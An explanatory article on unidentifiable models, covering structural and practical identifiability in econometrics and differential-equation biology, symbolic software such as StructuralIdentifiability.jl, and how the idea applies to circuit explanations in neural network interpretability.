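# Unidentifiable models: how statistics, econometrics and systems biology handle them, and what neural network interpretation can use

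## What it means for a model to be unidentifiable

A model is unidentifiable when different values of its parameters predict the same data, so no amount of that data can show which values are right. Economists have known about the problem since the early twentieth century, when they tried to work out supply and demand curves from market prices. Biologists run into it when they estimate reaction rates they cannot measure directly. It has also come up recently in neural network research, in a somewhat different form.

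The smallest example has two parameters:

y = a·b·x

Suppose y = abx, and an experimenter sets x and measures y. If the true values are a = 2 and b = 3, y is always six times x. The same would be true if a were 1 and b were 6, or if a were −12 and b were −½. Every pair whose product is 6 fits the data perfectly, so the data determine ab but not a or b individually.

Models used in practice contain the same pattern, though it is usually harder to see. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) gives the example of a substance that decays according to dx/dt = −pqx. The solution is x(0)·exp(−pqt), so even a perfect record of the decay determines the product pq but not p or q separately.

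### The definition, and why more data do not help

Real measurements are noisy, so a model predicts a probability distribution for the data. The model is a map from its parameters θ (here the pair a, b) to the distribution P_θ that they imply. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a review for systems biologists, calls a model identifiable when this map is one-to-one, meaning that different parameter values always give different distributions. Two parameter values that give the same distribution, such as (2, 3) and (1, 6), are *observationally equivalent*.

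That definition does not depend on sample size. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, credit the economist Tjalling Koopmans with coining the word "identifiability" in 1949. Koopmans wanted to separate the variability of finite samples from the limits on what one can infer "even from an infinite number of observations".

The toy model shows both problems when random noise with standard deviation σ is added to each reading of y. The least-squares estimate of the product ab then has a standard error of σ/√(Σx²), and taking a hundred times as many readings at the same inputs cuts it to a tenth. The pairs (a, b) that fit the data form a band around the curve ab = 6. More readings make the band thinner, but it still runs to infinity at both ends, so a remains as uncertain as before.

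A different kind of measurement would help. If the two multiplications happen one after the other, and the experimenter can measure the intermediate value b·x, they can calculate b and then use it to find a. This is why Alsammani specifies that more data cannot fix this kind of failure *under a fixed measurement scheme*.

Supply and demand, the textbook case in economics, works the same way. Each recorded price and quantity is a point where a supply curve crosses a demand curve. In 1915, Philip Wright pointed out that an apparently upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really the supply curve, traced out as demand shifted (Lewbel 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). More years of the same records would have made the estimate of the supply curve more precise without revealing the slope of the demand curve.

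### Identifiable quantities in unidentifiable models

Predicting y does not require knowing a and b separately. At x = 10, every admissible pair predicts 60. Preston and colleagues give a slightly more complex example, the model θ₁·exp(θ₂x + θ₃). Raising θ₃ and scaling θ₁ down to match leaves the curve unchanged, so neither parameter is identifiable. The combination θ₁·exp(θ₃) is identifiable, and so is θ₂ as long as θ₁ is not zero.

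However, Preston and colleagues also point out that a parameter that made no difference where the model was fitted can become critical where someone uses it. Suppose an engineer bypasses the first stage of the toy system, which multiplies by b, so that y = a·x. The pairs that all gave 60 can now predict any value. Whether non-identifiability matters therefore depends on the question, so it helps to state the question first. A study's *estimand* is the precisely defined quantity that the study is meant to determine.

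Basse and Bojinov build their general definition around this idea, using the set of possibilities under consideration, a function that returns what we would observe in each possibility, and another that returns the estimand. The estimand is identifiable at a given observation if it has the same value in every possibility that would produce that observation. If it has several values, they form the *identified set*, which Basse and Bojinov call the "identification region".

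In the toy model, (a, b) can be any pair of numbers, and unlimited data determine only that their product is 6. The identified set for the estimand ab is therefore the single number 6, while the identified set for a is every number except zero. If the estimand is whether a and b have the same sign, the identified set contains only "yes".

The older definition, which requires a one-to-one map from parameters, is hard to apply when the estimand is only part or a function of the parameters, and it cannot be applied where no parameters exist. Basse and Bojinov's definition covers both cases. One of their examples is a survey with nonrespondents. The observation is the distribution of the answers received, together with the response rate, and the estimand is the average over everybody. If an answer can be any real number, then so can the average among nonrespondents, and so can the overall average,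 however few nonrespondents there are. If whether people respond is independent of what their answer would be, the overall average equals the average among respondents.

That last step is an *identifying assumption*, a condition that the data do not themselves establish. It rules out some of the possibilities, which makes the estimand identifiable or shrinks its identified set. In the toy model, we could assume that a is above 0 and at most 1, and that b is above 0 and at most 2. If the observed product is 1, the identified set for a shrinks to the interval from ½ to 1. If the product is 2, the only solution is a = 1 and b = 2, so a is identifiable at that observation, though not at others. If the product is 3, the assumption is false, because it allows a product of at most 2.

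Assuming that b = 2, by contrast, makes a identifiable whatever the product is, and no product could contradict the assumption. Basse and Bojinov, following the econometrician Charles Manski, call an assumption *refutable* if some possible observation would rule it out and *irrefutable* otherwise. An exact answer that rests on an irrefutable assumption deserves some suspicion. If the product is 6, assuming b = 2 gives a = 3, but assuming b = 1 gives a = 6 and fits the data equally well.

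### Global or local, structural or practical, point or partial

A parameter value is *globally* identifiable if no other value is observationally equivalent to it, and *locally* identifiable if no nearby value is. Preston and colleagues illustrate the difference with exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t), a sum of two decaying terms. Swapping the rates leaves the sum unchanged, so the data can determine the two rates but not which is θ₁ and which is θ₂. Lewbel gives the example Y = (X − θ)² + e, where all we know about the error e is that it averages zero. This leads to a quadratic equation for θ. If X averages 1 and the true θ is 3, then −1 also satisfies the equation, and in Lewbel's words "no amount of data" can show which root is correct. Knowing the sign of θ would be enough to choose between them. The toy model is not even locally identifiable, because other pairs on the curve lie arbitrarily close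 to (2, 3).

A model's parameters are *structurally* identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would determine them. *Practical* identifiability is about how well the data at hand can do so. Preston and colleagues use the example f(θ) = 1 + 1/θ, which takes a different value for every positive θ, so θ is structurally identifiable. But if θ is 100, then f is 1.01, and ten readings with a noise level of 0.1 can't distinguish that from 1, the value f approaches as θ grows without limit. The data therefore set no upper limit on θ. With 2,500 readings, the standard error falls to 0.002, and a 95% interval centred on the true value of f would put θ between about 72 and 164.

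Definitions of practical identifiability are looser. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis* (2025) notes that none is universally accepted. Preston and colleagues require the uncertainty to be "acceptably low", which is a matter of judgment. In *On structural and practical identifiability*, Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) require every estimated parameter to have a confidence interval of finite size. Their definition is more useful because it clearly separates practical from structural non-identifiability. Enough further measurements of the same quantities will make the interval finite for a practically non-identifiable parameter, but never for a structurally non-identifiable one.

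The remaining pair of terms describes the size of the identified set. An estimand is *point* identified if the set holds one value, and *partially* identified (or set identified) if it holds several but the data still exclude something. Lewbel's example is a household budget. If we observe only that families spend 30% of their money on food on average, the average share spent on clothing must lie between 0 and 70%. This interval is wide, but it rules out any average share above 70% and requires no assumption beyond the arithmetic of budgets. Partial identification ranges from intervals so narrow that the remaining uncertainty hardly matters to intervals that exclude almost nothing.

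These are only some of the terms in use. Lewbel counts well over two dozen in econometrics alone, from "Bayesian identification" to "weak identification", and argues that identification "really means just one thing": the population behind the data uniquely determines the quantity. Much of the variety comes from what each author treats as known to begin with. For example, anyone who knows a variable's whole distribution knows its average. But suppose the average is 5, and we treat as known only which numbers ζ minimise the expected squared distance between the variable and |ζ|. Both 5 and −5 do, so the average is no longer identified. A claim that a quantity is not identified is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what is treated as known.

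"Weak identification" is the term most likely to mislead, because a weakly identified parameter is still point identified. However, the usual formulas for standard errors describe its uncertainty poorly, typically because calculating the estimate involves dividing by something close to zero. Lewbel stresses that weak identification is a matter of degree and depends on sample size, so a parameter may be weakly identified with 100 observations and strongly identified with 1,000.

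### Neural networks, where anyone can read the parameters

A neural network is a large function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, its *weights*, which an automatic training procedure sets. An input passes through layers of simple components, each of which computes its output from the outputs of earlier ones. A component's output on a particular input is its *activation*. The language model GPT-2 small, which predicts the next word of a text, is a common test case. *MechRL* (2026) treats it as a graph of 144 attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and 12 MLP layers, which process each position separately, with connections between them.

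Anyone who has the file of a neural network's weights can read them exactly instead of estimating them, compute every activation and rerun the network as often as they like. The explanation of the network's behaviour is still in doubt. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the models' internal workings, often explains a behaviour with a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of that behaviour.

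Take a sentence that begins "After Anna and Tom met, Tom gave the keys to". A good language model continues with "Anna", and one can measure how strongly it prefers that name to "Tom". To find the components responsible, researchers intervene. In *patching*, they also run the network on a contrasting sentence, say one in which Anna gives the keys. Then they return to the original sentence, overwrite one component's activation with its value from the contrasting run, and see how far the preference moves. In *ablation*, they overwrite the activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. (Some authors also count a value borrowed from another input as ablation, and call it resampling.)

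A candidate circuit then faces a test of *faithfulness*: run it with the rest of the network ablated or patched, and see how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores it as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full network) − m(nothing))

where m is the average of the chosen measure and "nothing" means that every component is ablated. If the preference for "Anna" is 4 in the full network, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.65 with only the circuit intact, the score is 3.15/3.5, or 0.9. A perfect circuit scores 1.

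The number depends on the type of ablation, and changing the type can even reverse the ranking of methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this work, therefore reports several checks side by side. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) argues that a high score shows how much of the behaviour the circuit can support by itself, but not how much the intact network relies on it, since other components may compensate for its removal.

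Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied the statistical term to neural network interpretation. They call an explanation identifiable if exactly one explanation meets a fixed set of criteria. In networks small enough to check every candidate, they found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Running two such circuits on more inputs of the same kind is like collecting more pairs of x and y in the toy model: the scores become more certain, but the circuits remain tied. Unlike the experimenter who could see only x and y, the researcher can read or overwrite every intermediate value, the counterpart of b·x. But someone still has to decide which of those values a correct explanation must get right, and a faithfulness score computed from the network's output alone does not test any of them.

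## Testing whether perfect data would settle the parameters

Structural identifiability depends only on a model's equations and on what the experiment records, so researchers can check it before they collect any data. In the standard check for differential equation models, the modeller writes down the equations, the measured quantities, any inputs the experimenter controls, and whatever is known about the starting state. The modeller then eliminates every unmeasured variable and sees which parameters the remaining equations determine.

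The idea goes back to Bellman and Åström (1970). In *On Structural Identifiability*, they asked how far measurements of a system's inputs and outputs can reveal its internal structure, and which experiments would determine its internal couplings uniquely. They were mainly interested in compartmental models, which follow a substance as it moves between pools such as blood and tissue. Jacquez and Greif credit them with introducing the term "structural identifiability".

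### Eliminating an unmeasured variable

Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, give a small example with two pools:

X₁′ = −aX₁ + bX₂

X₂′ = cX₁ − dX₂

A prime means the rate of change over time. The four rates a, b, c and d are unknown, and the experimenter measures only X₁. To get rid of X₂, differentiate the first equation, which gives X₁″ = −aX₁′ + bX₂′. The second equation supplies X₂′, so X₁″ = −aX₁′ + bcX₁ − bdX₂. The first equation also shows that bX₂ = X₁′ + aX₁, and substituting this leaves

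X₁″ + (a + d)X₁′ + (ad − bc)X₁ = 0

This is the model's *input-output equation*. It contains the parameters, the measured quantity and its derivatives, and nothing else. (If the experimenter controlled an input, that would appear too.) A perfect record of X₁ gives X₁, X₁′ and X₁″ at every moment. Writing the equation at two moments therefore gives two linear equations for the two unknown coefficients, so a + d and ad − bc are identifiable. The four rates themselves are not, because many choices of them give the same two coefficients. Here are two:

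| | a | b | c | d | X₁ at start | X₂ at start | a + d | ad − bc | X₁ at t = 1 | X₂ at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.289 | 0.189 |
| Second | 2.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.289 | 0.334 |

In both rows X₁ starts at 1 with a slope of −1. A second-order equation of this kind has only one solution with a given starting value and slope, so the two versions of X₁ are identical at all later times, even though the hidden pools differ from the start. If another experiment determined d, we could calculate a and the product bc, but not b and c individually.

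### Automating the elimination

Substitution by hand soon becomes unmanageable in larger models. Differential algebra makes it systematic by treating x, x′, x″ and so on as separate unknowns in a system of polynomial equations. A program differentiates the equations, adding new ones to the system, until it can eliminate all the unmeasured variables. In *Differential elimination for dynamical models via projections with applications to structural identifiability*, Dong, Goodbrake and colleagues (2021) illustrate a step with x′ = x and the output y = x² + u, where u is a controlled input. Differentiating the output gives y′ = 2xx′ + u′ = 2x² + u′. Substituting x² = y − u eliminates x and gives y′ = 2y − 2u + u′.

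Their algorithm replaces the hidden variables one at a time, using the degrees of the polynomials to choose the next one at each step. Each replacement can introduce spurious factors, which make later steps much slower. Removing some of these factors early, through a change of variables, cut the time for one epidemic model from more than five hours to 29 seconds. *Generalizing the differential algebra approach to input-output equations in structural identifiability* (Eisenberg, 2013) showed that ordinary substitution and several algebraic methods all produce valid input-output equations, and that switching methods can make a difficult model tractable.

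The program must then work back from the coefficients to the parameters. Ovchinnikov, Pogudin and Thompson (2019), in *Input-output equations and identifiability of linear ODE models*, use a drug model in which a known infusion u enters the blood and the experimenter measures the amount y in a tissue. Call the rate of transfer into the tissue k, the rate of return r and the rate of elimination from the blood e. The input-output equation is

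y″ + (e + r + k)y′ + er·y = ku

The right-hand side gives k, and the other coefficients then give e + r and er. If the sum is 3 and the product is 2, the two rates are 1 and 2, but either could be the elimination rate. Both rates are therefore locally but not globally identifiable. Alsammani simulated both assignments from the same starting dose, and the tissue curves differed by about 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error.

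Programs can find such duplicates by choosing random parameter values, calculating the coefficients and checking whether any other values produce the same coefficients. An unlucky choice can give the wrong answer. Dong and colleagues bounded the probability of this, so users can set the error rate they will accept.

### The rank test

Local identifiability is much easier to test. The test relies on a result from econometrics. In *Identification in Parametric Models*, Rothenberg (1971) proved that, under weak conditions, a model's parameters are locally identifiable exactly when its Fisher information matrix is nonsingular. This matrix measures how strongly small changes in each combination of parameters affect the data. It is singular, meaning its determinant is zero, when changing some combination has no effect.

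Take the earlier model y = abx at a = 2 and b = 3. A small increase in a raises y by 3x per unit, and a small increase in b raises it by 2x per unit. Up to a constant factor, the information matrix is

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 6 |
| b | 6 | 4 |

with determinant 9·4 − 6·6 = 0. The combination with no effect is a tiny step that raises a by two parts while lowering b by three, which is the direction of the curve ab = 6.

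The notes *Rothenberg (1971)* state the main condition, that the rank of the matrix must be constant around the point being tested. Without that condition, the matrix can be singular even when the parameters are identifiable. For example, if y = θ³ plus noise, the information about θ is zero at θ = 0, yet no other value of θ gives the same distribution of data.

For differential equations, the usual version is an algorithm by Alexandre Sedoglavic. It picks random parameters and starting values, expands the output as a power series in time, and calculates how each coefficient of the series changes with each unknown. A parameter is locally identifiable if leaving it out lowers the rank of the resulting matrix. The two-pool model has six unknowns, counting the two starting values, but the future of X₁ depends only on its starting value, its starting slope and the two coefficients. The rank is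 therefore four, and the unknowns can change in two independent directions without affecting the data.

The running time of Sedoglavic's local test grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. Global analysis has no comparable guarantee, because elimination can produce equations with thousands of terms. But the local test cannot detect a distant alternative, such as the swapped rates in the drug model. Alsammani therefore recommends running the local test first. Parameters that fail it need no global test, although combinations of them may still be identifiable.

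### Software and its limits

Most symbolic programs use one of two approaches. DAISY, the web application COMBOS and the Julia package StructuralIdentifiability.jl eliminate hidden variables to obtain input-output equations. GenSSI, STRIKE-GOLDD and SIAN use power series, which SIAN combines with algebra to test for global identifiability.

The programs can differ greatly in speed. *SIAN* (2018) reports that the SIAN program analysed an HIV model in under a minute, while DAISY had not finished after 6,600 minutes, about four and a half days. A cholera model took SIAN 3 minutes, DAISY 30 and COMBOS 85. A pharmacokinetic model took SIAN 962 minutes, and none of the other programs solved it.

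The number of variables does not reliably predict how long an analysis will take. In the benchmarks by Dong and colleagues that Alsammani quotes, StructuralIdentifiability.jl needed about 400 seconds for a drug model with four state variables and seven parameters. A cell-signalling model with twelve state variables and 22 parameters took about 40 seconds, but one with fifteen state variables did not finish within five hours. These timings are several years old and the package has improved since, so Alsammani does not name a maximum size and suggests trying the actual model with a time limit. Asking about a single parameter saves less time than expected, because the package still performs the elimination for the whole model.

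The range of models a program accepts matters as well as its speed. *STRIKE-GOLDD 4.0* (Díaz-Seoane, Rey Barreiro and Villaverde, 2022) describes a toolbox that accepts unknown inputs and equations that are not ratios of polynomials, which many faster programs cannot handle. Version 4.0 also added a quicker algorithm for models whose equations are ratios of polynomials. *Benchmarking tools for a priori identifiability analysis* (Rey Barreiro and Villaverde, 2023) compares 13 programs in seven programming languages on 25 case studies and offers guidelines for choosing among them.

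Alsammani's 2026 tutorial is a good place to start for anyone who uses Julia. Its six case studies took less than 0.2 seconds each on a laptop, though none has more than five state variables. One is a standard model of a viral infection, with uninfected cells T, infected cells I and free virus V:

T′ = s − d_T·T − βTV

I′ = βTV − δI

V′ = pI − cV

If doctors measure only the virus, V, the package classifies the infection rate β and the death rate of uninfected cells d_T as globally identifiable. The rates c and δ, at which virus and infected cells disappear, are only locally identifiable because swapping their values can give the same V. The supply of new cells s and the production of virus p are not identifiable at all, since doubling both cell populations and s while halving p leaves V unchanged. The package also returns combinations that the data determine, d_T, β, c + δ, cδ and ps, which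 a modeller can use to rewrite the model.

Alsammani supports the software's results with arguments like the doubling one, and simulates some of the supposedly equivalent parameter sets. The simulations are worth copying because they take seconds and can expose a mistake in the equations. Another check is to run a second program, as *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl* (2025) does for selected models with SIAN and STRIKE-GOLDD.

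### When the verdict does not fit the experiment

Most programs treat the starting state as unknown and *generic*, meaning their results hold for almost every starting state but may fail at special ones. Real experiments often begin at special states, such as having no drug in the tissue before a first dose.

In the two-pool model, this can help or hurt. If the experimenter knows that the second pool starts empty, then X₁′ = −aX₁ at the start, so the initial slope gives a, and the sum a + d then gives d. A known but nonzero starting value would not give a, because the slope would also depend on b. Now suppose the rates are again (2, 1, 1, 3) and the pools start at 1 and about 0.618. The second pool then stays at 0.618 times the first, and X₁ decays as a single exponential with a rate of about 1.382. The data determine only that rate, so even a + d and ad − bc can no longer be identified separately.

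StructuralIdentifiability.jl has an experimental option to declare starting values known, but it treats them as generic too, so neither effect would appear in its output. Alsammani also warns about starting values that depend on the parameters, such as a steady state before infection. The modeller has to impose that relation, because the default analysis treats the starting values and the parameters as independent.

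Conserved quantities cause a subtler problem. The input-output method assumes that the experiment determines the coefficients of the equation, but a quantity that never changes may not supply enough independent information to do so. Alsammani reproduces an example by Hong and colleagues:

x′ = 0, y₁ = x, y₂ = θx + θ²

One experiment may not determine the parameter θ, even though θ looks globally identifiable because it appears by itself as a coefficient in the input-output equations. The experiment yields just two constant readings, and if they are y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 6, θ could be 2 or −3. A second experiment with x = 2 would show which value is correct, because y₂ would be 8 if θ is 2 and 3 if θ is −3.

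DAISY wrongly reports θ as globally identifiable from a single experiment. StructuralIdentifiability.jl also prints "globally", but with a warning that the result holds only across several experiments, so a user who overlooks the warning would make the same mistake. The package checks whether one trajectory provides enough independent equations to solve for the coefficients. The check succeeded for all but one model in Dong and colleagues' benchmark collection, which suggests the problem is uncommon in practice.

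Theory can rule the problem out in advance for some models. Hong's example contradicts the statement in Eisenberg's 2013 paper that the coefficients determine identifiability for every model made of ratios of polynomials. But Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2019) proved the claim for linear models with one output, including the two-pool and drug models above. Ovchinnikov, Pogudin and Thompson (2020), in *Parameter identifiability and input-output equations*, proved that it also holds whenever no ratio of polynomials in the model's variables stays constant over time.

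However, repeating an experiment does not remove every ambiguity. In the drug model, swapping the elimination and return rates leaves the tissue curve unchanged for every infusion if the unmeasured starting amount in the blood is adjusted to match. The two rates would therefore remain interchangeable after any number of experiments with the same design.

Rewriting a model's equations to suit the software can also change the result. Suppose an epidemic grows according to C′ = rC^α, where C counts the cases so far and the data are the new cases C′. The software needs ratios of polynomials, and C^α is not one when α is unknown. Defining x = rC^α gives a system it accepts, C′ = x, x′ = αx²/C, and the package correctly finds that α is identifiable, from which r follows. Defining w = C^α instead gives C′ = rw, w′ = αrw²/C, and the package reports that r is not identifiable. This second system omits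 the requirement that w initially equal C^α, so it allows solutions that the original model does not.

### When a whole function is unknown

Modellers increasingly leave part of an equation unspecified and train a neural network to fill it in. In June 2026, Loman and colleagues extended the test to these models by asking whether perfect data would determine both an unknown function f and any unknown parameters.

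Sometimes perfect data clearly would not settle the parameters. In X′ = f(X) − dX, where f is a learned function and d is the decay rate, the data determine only the right-hand side as a whole. Raising d by 1 and adding X to f(X) leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so even perfect measurements of X can't separate f from d.

Elimination handles less obvious cases. In one of their examples, two substances activate each other:

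X₁′ = f(X₂) − cX₁

X₂′ = X₁ − dX₂

If only X₂ is measured, eliminating X₁ gives X₂″ = −(c + d)X₂′ + f(X₂) − cdX₂. The data determine c + d and the function f(x) − cdx, but not f itself. For example, changing (c, d) from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.5) raises cd from 0.24 to 0.30, and adding 0.06x to f leaves the equation unchanged. If the two decay rates are known to be equal, c + d determines both of them and f becomes identifiable.

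Measuring X₁ instead also makes f, c and d identifiable, as long as d is not zero and f is locally invertible and not a straight line. Loman and colleagues tested this by fitting the model to simulated data from eight starting states. With measurements of X₁, the 25 best fits all recovered the true function. With measurements of X₂, the best fits included a wide range of functions that differed from the true one by roughly a straight line, as the algebra predicts.

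An unknown function can be unidentifiable even when nothing else is unknown. In the system X₁′ = f(X₂) − X₁, X₂′ = (X₁ − 1)X₂, the second equation does not fix the units of X₂. If only X₁ is measured, stretching f horizontally and rescaling X₂ to match leaves the data unchanged.

These results bear on whether combining known equations with a neural network is worthwhile. If every variable is measured, a model in which a network learns each rate of change from scratch is structurally identifiable. In several of the hybrid models that Loman and colleagues studied, the data determine only those total rates of change, so the known terms add no information.

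More specific knowledge about an unknown function can make the parameters identifiable. In a predator–prey model, suppose the prey grow at the rate αX₁ + f(X₁, X₂), where f represents the effect of predators. If f were unrestricted, adding a multiple of X₁ to it could offset any change in α. But f must be zero when there are no predators, and the added term would not be zero whenever prey were present. With a similar condition on the predators' equation, measuring both species determines both unknown functions and both growth parameters.

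## Removing exact ambiguity: conventions, new parameters, restrictions and new measurements

When a test shows that a model is unidentifiable, the modeller can pick one of the equivalent versions by convention, rewrite the model in terms of what the data do determine, add a restriction, or measure something else. Conventions and rewriting don't change the model's predictions for the data, so they need no evidence. A restriction is a claim about the world, so it needs a reason from outside the data. A new measurement takes time and money, but it can make such a claim unnecessary.

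### Choosing a convention

In 1894 the statistician Karl Pearson fitted a *mixture model* to the body proportions of shore crabs, because a colleague suspected that a lopsided histogram came from two diverging groups. The model adds two normal distributions, each with its own mean, spread and weight (its share of the population). If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7 and the means are 2 and 5, either group can be called "component 1" without changing the predicted histogram. With three components there are six equivalent labellings.

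Green (2017), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, argues that this should hardly be called non-identifiability, since the labels only pair each component's parameters with its weight. The list of pairs can still be identifiable. Henry Teicher proved in 1963 that it is identifiable for mixtures of normal distributions but not for mixtures of binomial distributions. For example, if half the coins in a bag land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%, a single toss of a randomly drawn coin has a 50% chance of heads. The chance is also 50% if the two rates are 40% and 60%, and no labelling rule can remove that ambiguity.

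Sorting the components by their means settles the labels. Sorting after fitting is safer, and *Bayesian Inference on Mixtures of Distributions* (2008) notes that this is always possible. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) warns that imposing an order on the weights biases the estimates of the components' other parameters. Questions that don't mention labels, such as how large the more variable group is, have the same answer under every labelling.

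Factor analysis has a larger class of equivalents. It explains people's scores on several tests as weighted sums of a few hidden factors, plus separate noise in each test. The weights are called *loadings*, and the standard model takes the factors to be normal and uncorrelated, each with variance one. Here are two sets of loadings for the same three tests:

| Test | Version A, factor 1 | Version A, factor 2 | Version B, factor 1 | Version B, factor 2 |
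|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Vocabulary | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Word problems | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

The covariance of two tests is the sum, over the factors, of the products of their loadings. For arithmetic and word problems, this is 0.25 + 0 in version A and 0.21 + 0.04 in version B. The variances and the other covariances also match. Since means and covariances determine a normal distribution, no number of test-takers could distinguish the versions. B is A with the factors rotated, yet A looks like separate numerical and verbal abilities, while B looks like one general ability plus a contrast between words and numbers.

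Rotation methods choose the version that is easiest to interpret, as *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (2024) explains. Another common approach fixes some loadings in advance. With r uncorrelated factors, this takes at least r(r − 1)/2 restrictions, according to *When it counts* (2023), and researchers usually set the loadings above the diagonal to zero and require those on the diagonal to be positive. With two factors, the first test on the list then loads only on factor 1. Version A follows this rule, so arithmetic's zero loading on factor 2 comes from the convention, and it would be a mistake to report it as a discovery. If word problems had been listed first, they would have had the zero loading and arithmetic would have loaded on both factors.

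The other zero in version A differs because the data could contradict it. Since arithmetic loads only on factor 1, a zero loading for vocabulary on that factor implies that arithmetic and vocabulary scores are uncorrelated.

Even the usual rule can exclude the true loadings because, as *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (2025) points out, not every set of loadings can be rotated into the required form. If the first two tests both measure arithmetic, with loadings (0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0), the second cannot have the positive loading on factor 2 that the rule requires. *When it counts* proposes a more flexible triangular form that any set of loadings can take.

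Lewbel calls a normalisation "free" if it doesn't affect any quantity that people will interpret. Suppose the chance that someone buys a product is g(βx), where x describes the person and the increasing function g is unknown. Doubling β and compressing g to match leaves the predicted chances the same, so an economist who only wants those chances can set β to 1. But if βx is the number of dollars a person would pay on average, setting β to 1 changes that number. In that case, the prices offered to people in the survey determine the scale of β.

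### Rewriting the model in identifiable combinations

In the viral infection model, measurements of the virus V alone do not determine the supply of new cells s or the production of virus p, only their product. Multiplying both cell counts by p, and writing T* = pT, I* = pI and σ = ps, gives

T*′ = σ − d_T·T* − βT*V

I*′ = βT*V − δI*

V′ = I* − cV

The separate parameter p has gone and V behaves exactly as before. The only ambiguity left is the possible swap of c and δ.

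I* is now the rate at which infected cells release virus, rather than the number of infected cells. That is enough to answer some questions. For example, we can predict the effect of a drug that halves virus production by replacing I* with I*/2 in the last equation. But we would need to know p to predict the effect of transfusing a million healthy cells, because T* would rise by a million times p.

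A modeller can't always spot a substitution like this, so software looks for identifiable combinations in the coefficients of the input-output equations. Ovchinnikov, Pillay and colleagues (2020), in *Computing all identifiable functions of parameters for ODE models*, proved that those coefficients generate everything that sufficiently many different experiments would determine. One experiment may determine less, and they also gave an algorithm for that case. A variant of their example is

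x₁′ = 0, x₂′ = x₁x₂ + (ax₁ + b)u, y = x₂

where the experimenter controls u and measures y, and x₁ is a hidden constant. Both a and b appear as coefficients in the input-output equation. The algorithm arranges the terms of that equation and their derivatives in a matrix, and row reduction then gives the constants that a single run determines, here x₁ and ax₁ + b. Finally, it keeps only combinations that involve the parameters alone. In this model there are none, so one run says nothing definite about a or b.

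As in Hong's example, a second run with a different constant is enough to determine a and b. If the first run gives x₁ = 1 and ax₁ + b = 5, and the second gives 2 and 7, then a = 2 and b = 3.

### Adding a restriction: supply and demand

Some questions need the original parameters and no further experiment is possible. Economists are often in this position, and Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, worked out what they can do about supply and demand. Suppose the true curves for a crop are

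demand: q = 12 − 2p + u

supply: q = p + 3R + v

where p is now the price, q the quantity and R the rainfall. The terms u and v are shifts that nobody observes, and rainfall is independent of both. An economist knows which variables belong in each equation but not their coefficients, and allows each equation a constant (the one in the supply equation happens to be zero). Solving the two equations gives

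p = 4 − R + (u − v)/3

q = 4 + 2R + (u + 2v)/3

An extra unit of rain lowers the price by 1 and raises the quantity by 2. The economist can estimate both effects by regression, because rainfall is independent of u and v. Rain moves only the supply curve, so the market moves along the demand curve, whose slope must be 2/(−1) = −2. Even with unlimited data, regressing quantity on price would give a different slope, which is −1.73 if R, u and v are independent and each has variance one.

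The slope of supply remains unidentified. Koopmans imagines a prankster who mixes the two equations and passes off the result as one of them. For example, adding −½ times the demand equation to 3/2 times the supply equation gives

q = −6 + 2.5p + 4.5R + (3v − u)/2

Every observation satisfies this equation, and it has the form that the model prescribes for supply, so a supply slope of 2.5 fits as well as the true slope of 1. Mixing the equations can't produce a false demand equation, because any mixture would contain R.

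The method requires that rain have no effect on demand. Suppose wet weather also keeps shoppers at home and reduces demand by 0.6 per unit of rain. The price then changes by −1.2 and the quantity by 1.8, so the economist calculates a slope of −1.5 and cannot detect the mistake from the data. The method also fails if rain has no effect on supply, because price and quantity then do not respond to rain at all, but the economist can check for this in the data.

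One further restriction would identify supply. If consumers' income affects demand but not supply, the ratio of its effects on quantity and price gives the slope of supply. Alternatively, the economist could assume that u and v are independent. They can calculate u for every season from the known demand curve. Each unit of u raises both price and quantity by a third of a unit, so the slope of supply is 1.

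Some purposes don't require this. The two solved equations, which economists call the *reduced form*, contain only identifiable coefficients. They are enough to forecast price from rainfall as long as neither curve changes. Koopmans argues that the slopes matter when something does change, such as when a new tax alters how sellers or buyers behave.

### The order and rank conditions

Koopmans also states general conditions for linear models with G equations:

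- **Order condition:** the model must exclude at least G − 1 variables from an equation for that equation to be identifiable. More generally, it must place at least G − 1 linear restrictions on the equation's coefficients. This is necessary but not sufficient.
- **Rank condition:** take the excluded variables' coefficients in the other G − 1 equations and arrange them in a matrix. When exclusions are the only restrictions, the equation is identifiable exactly when this matrix has rank G − 1.

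In the crop example G is 2, so each equation must exclude at least one variable. The demand equation excludes rainfall, whose coefficient in the supply equation is 3, so demand meets both conditions. The supply equation excludes no variables, so it fails the order condition.

The difference between the order and rank conditions is clearer with three equations. Suppose the first equation excludes two variables, which satisfies the order condition, but both appear only in the second. The third equation then contributes a row of zeros to the matrix. The rank is 1 instead of the required 2, so we could add a multiple of the third equation to the first without violating the restrictions or changing the fit to the data.

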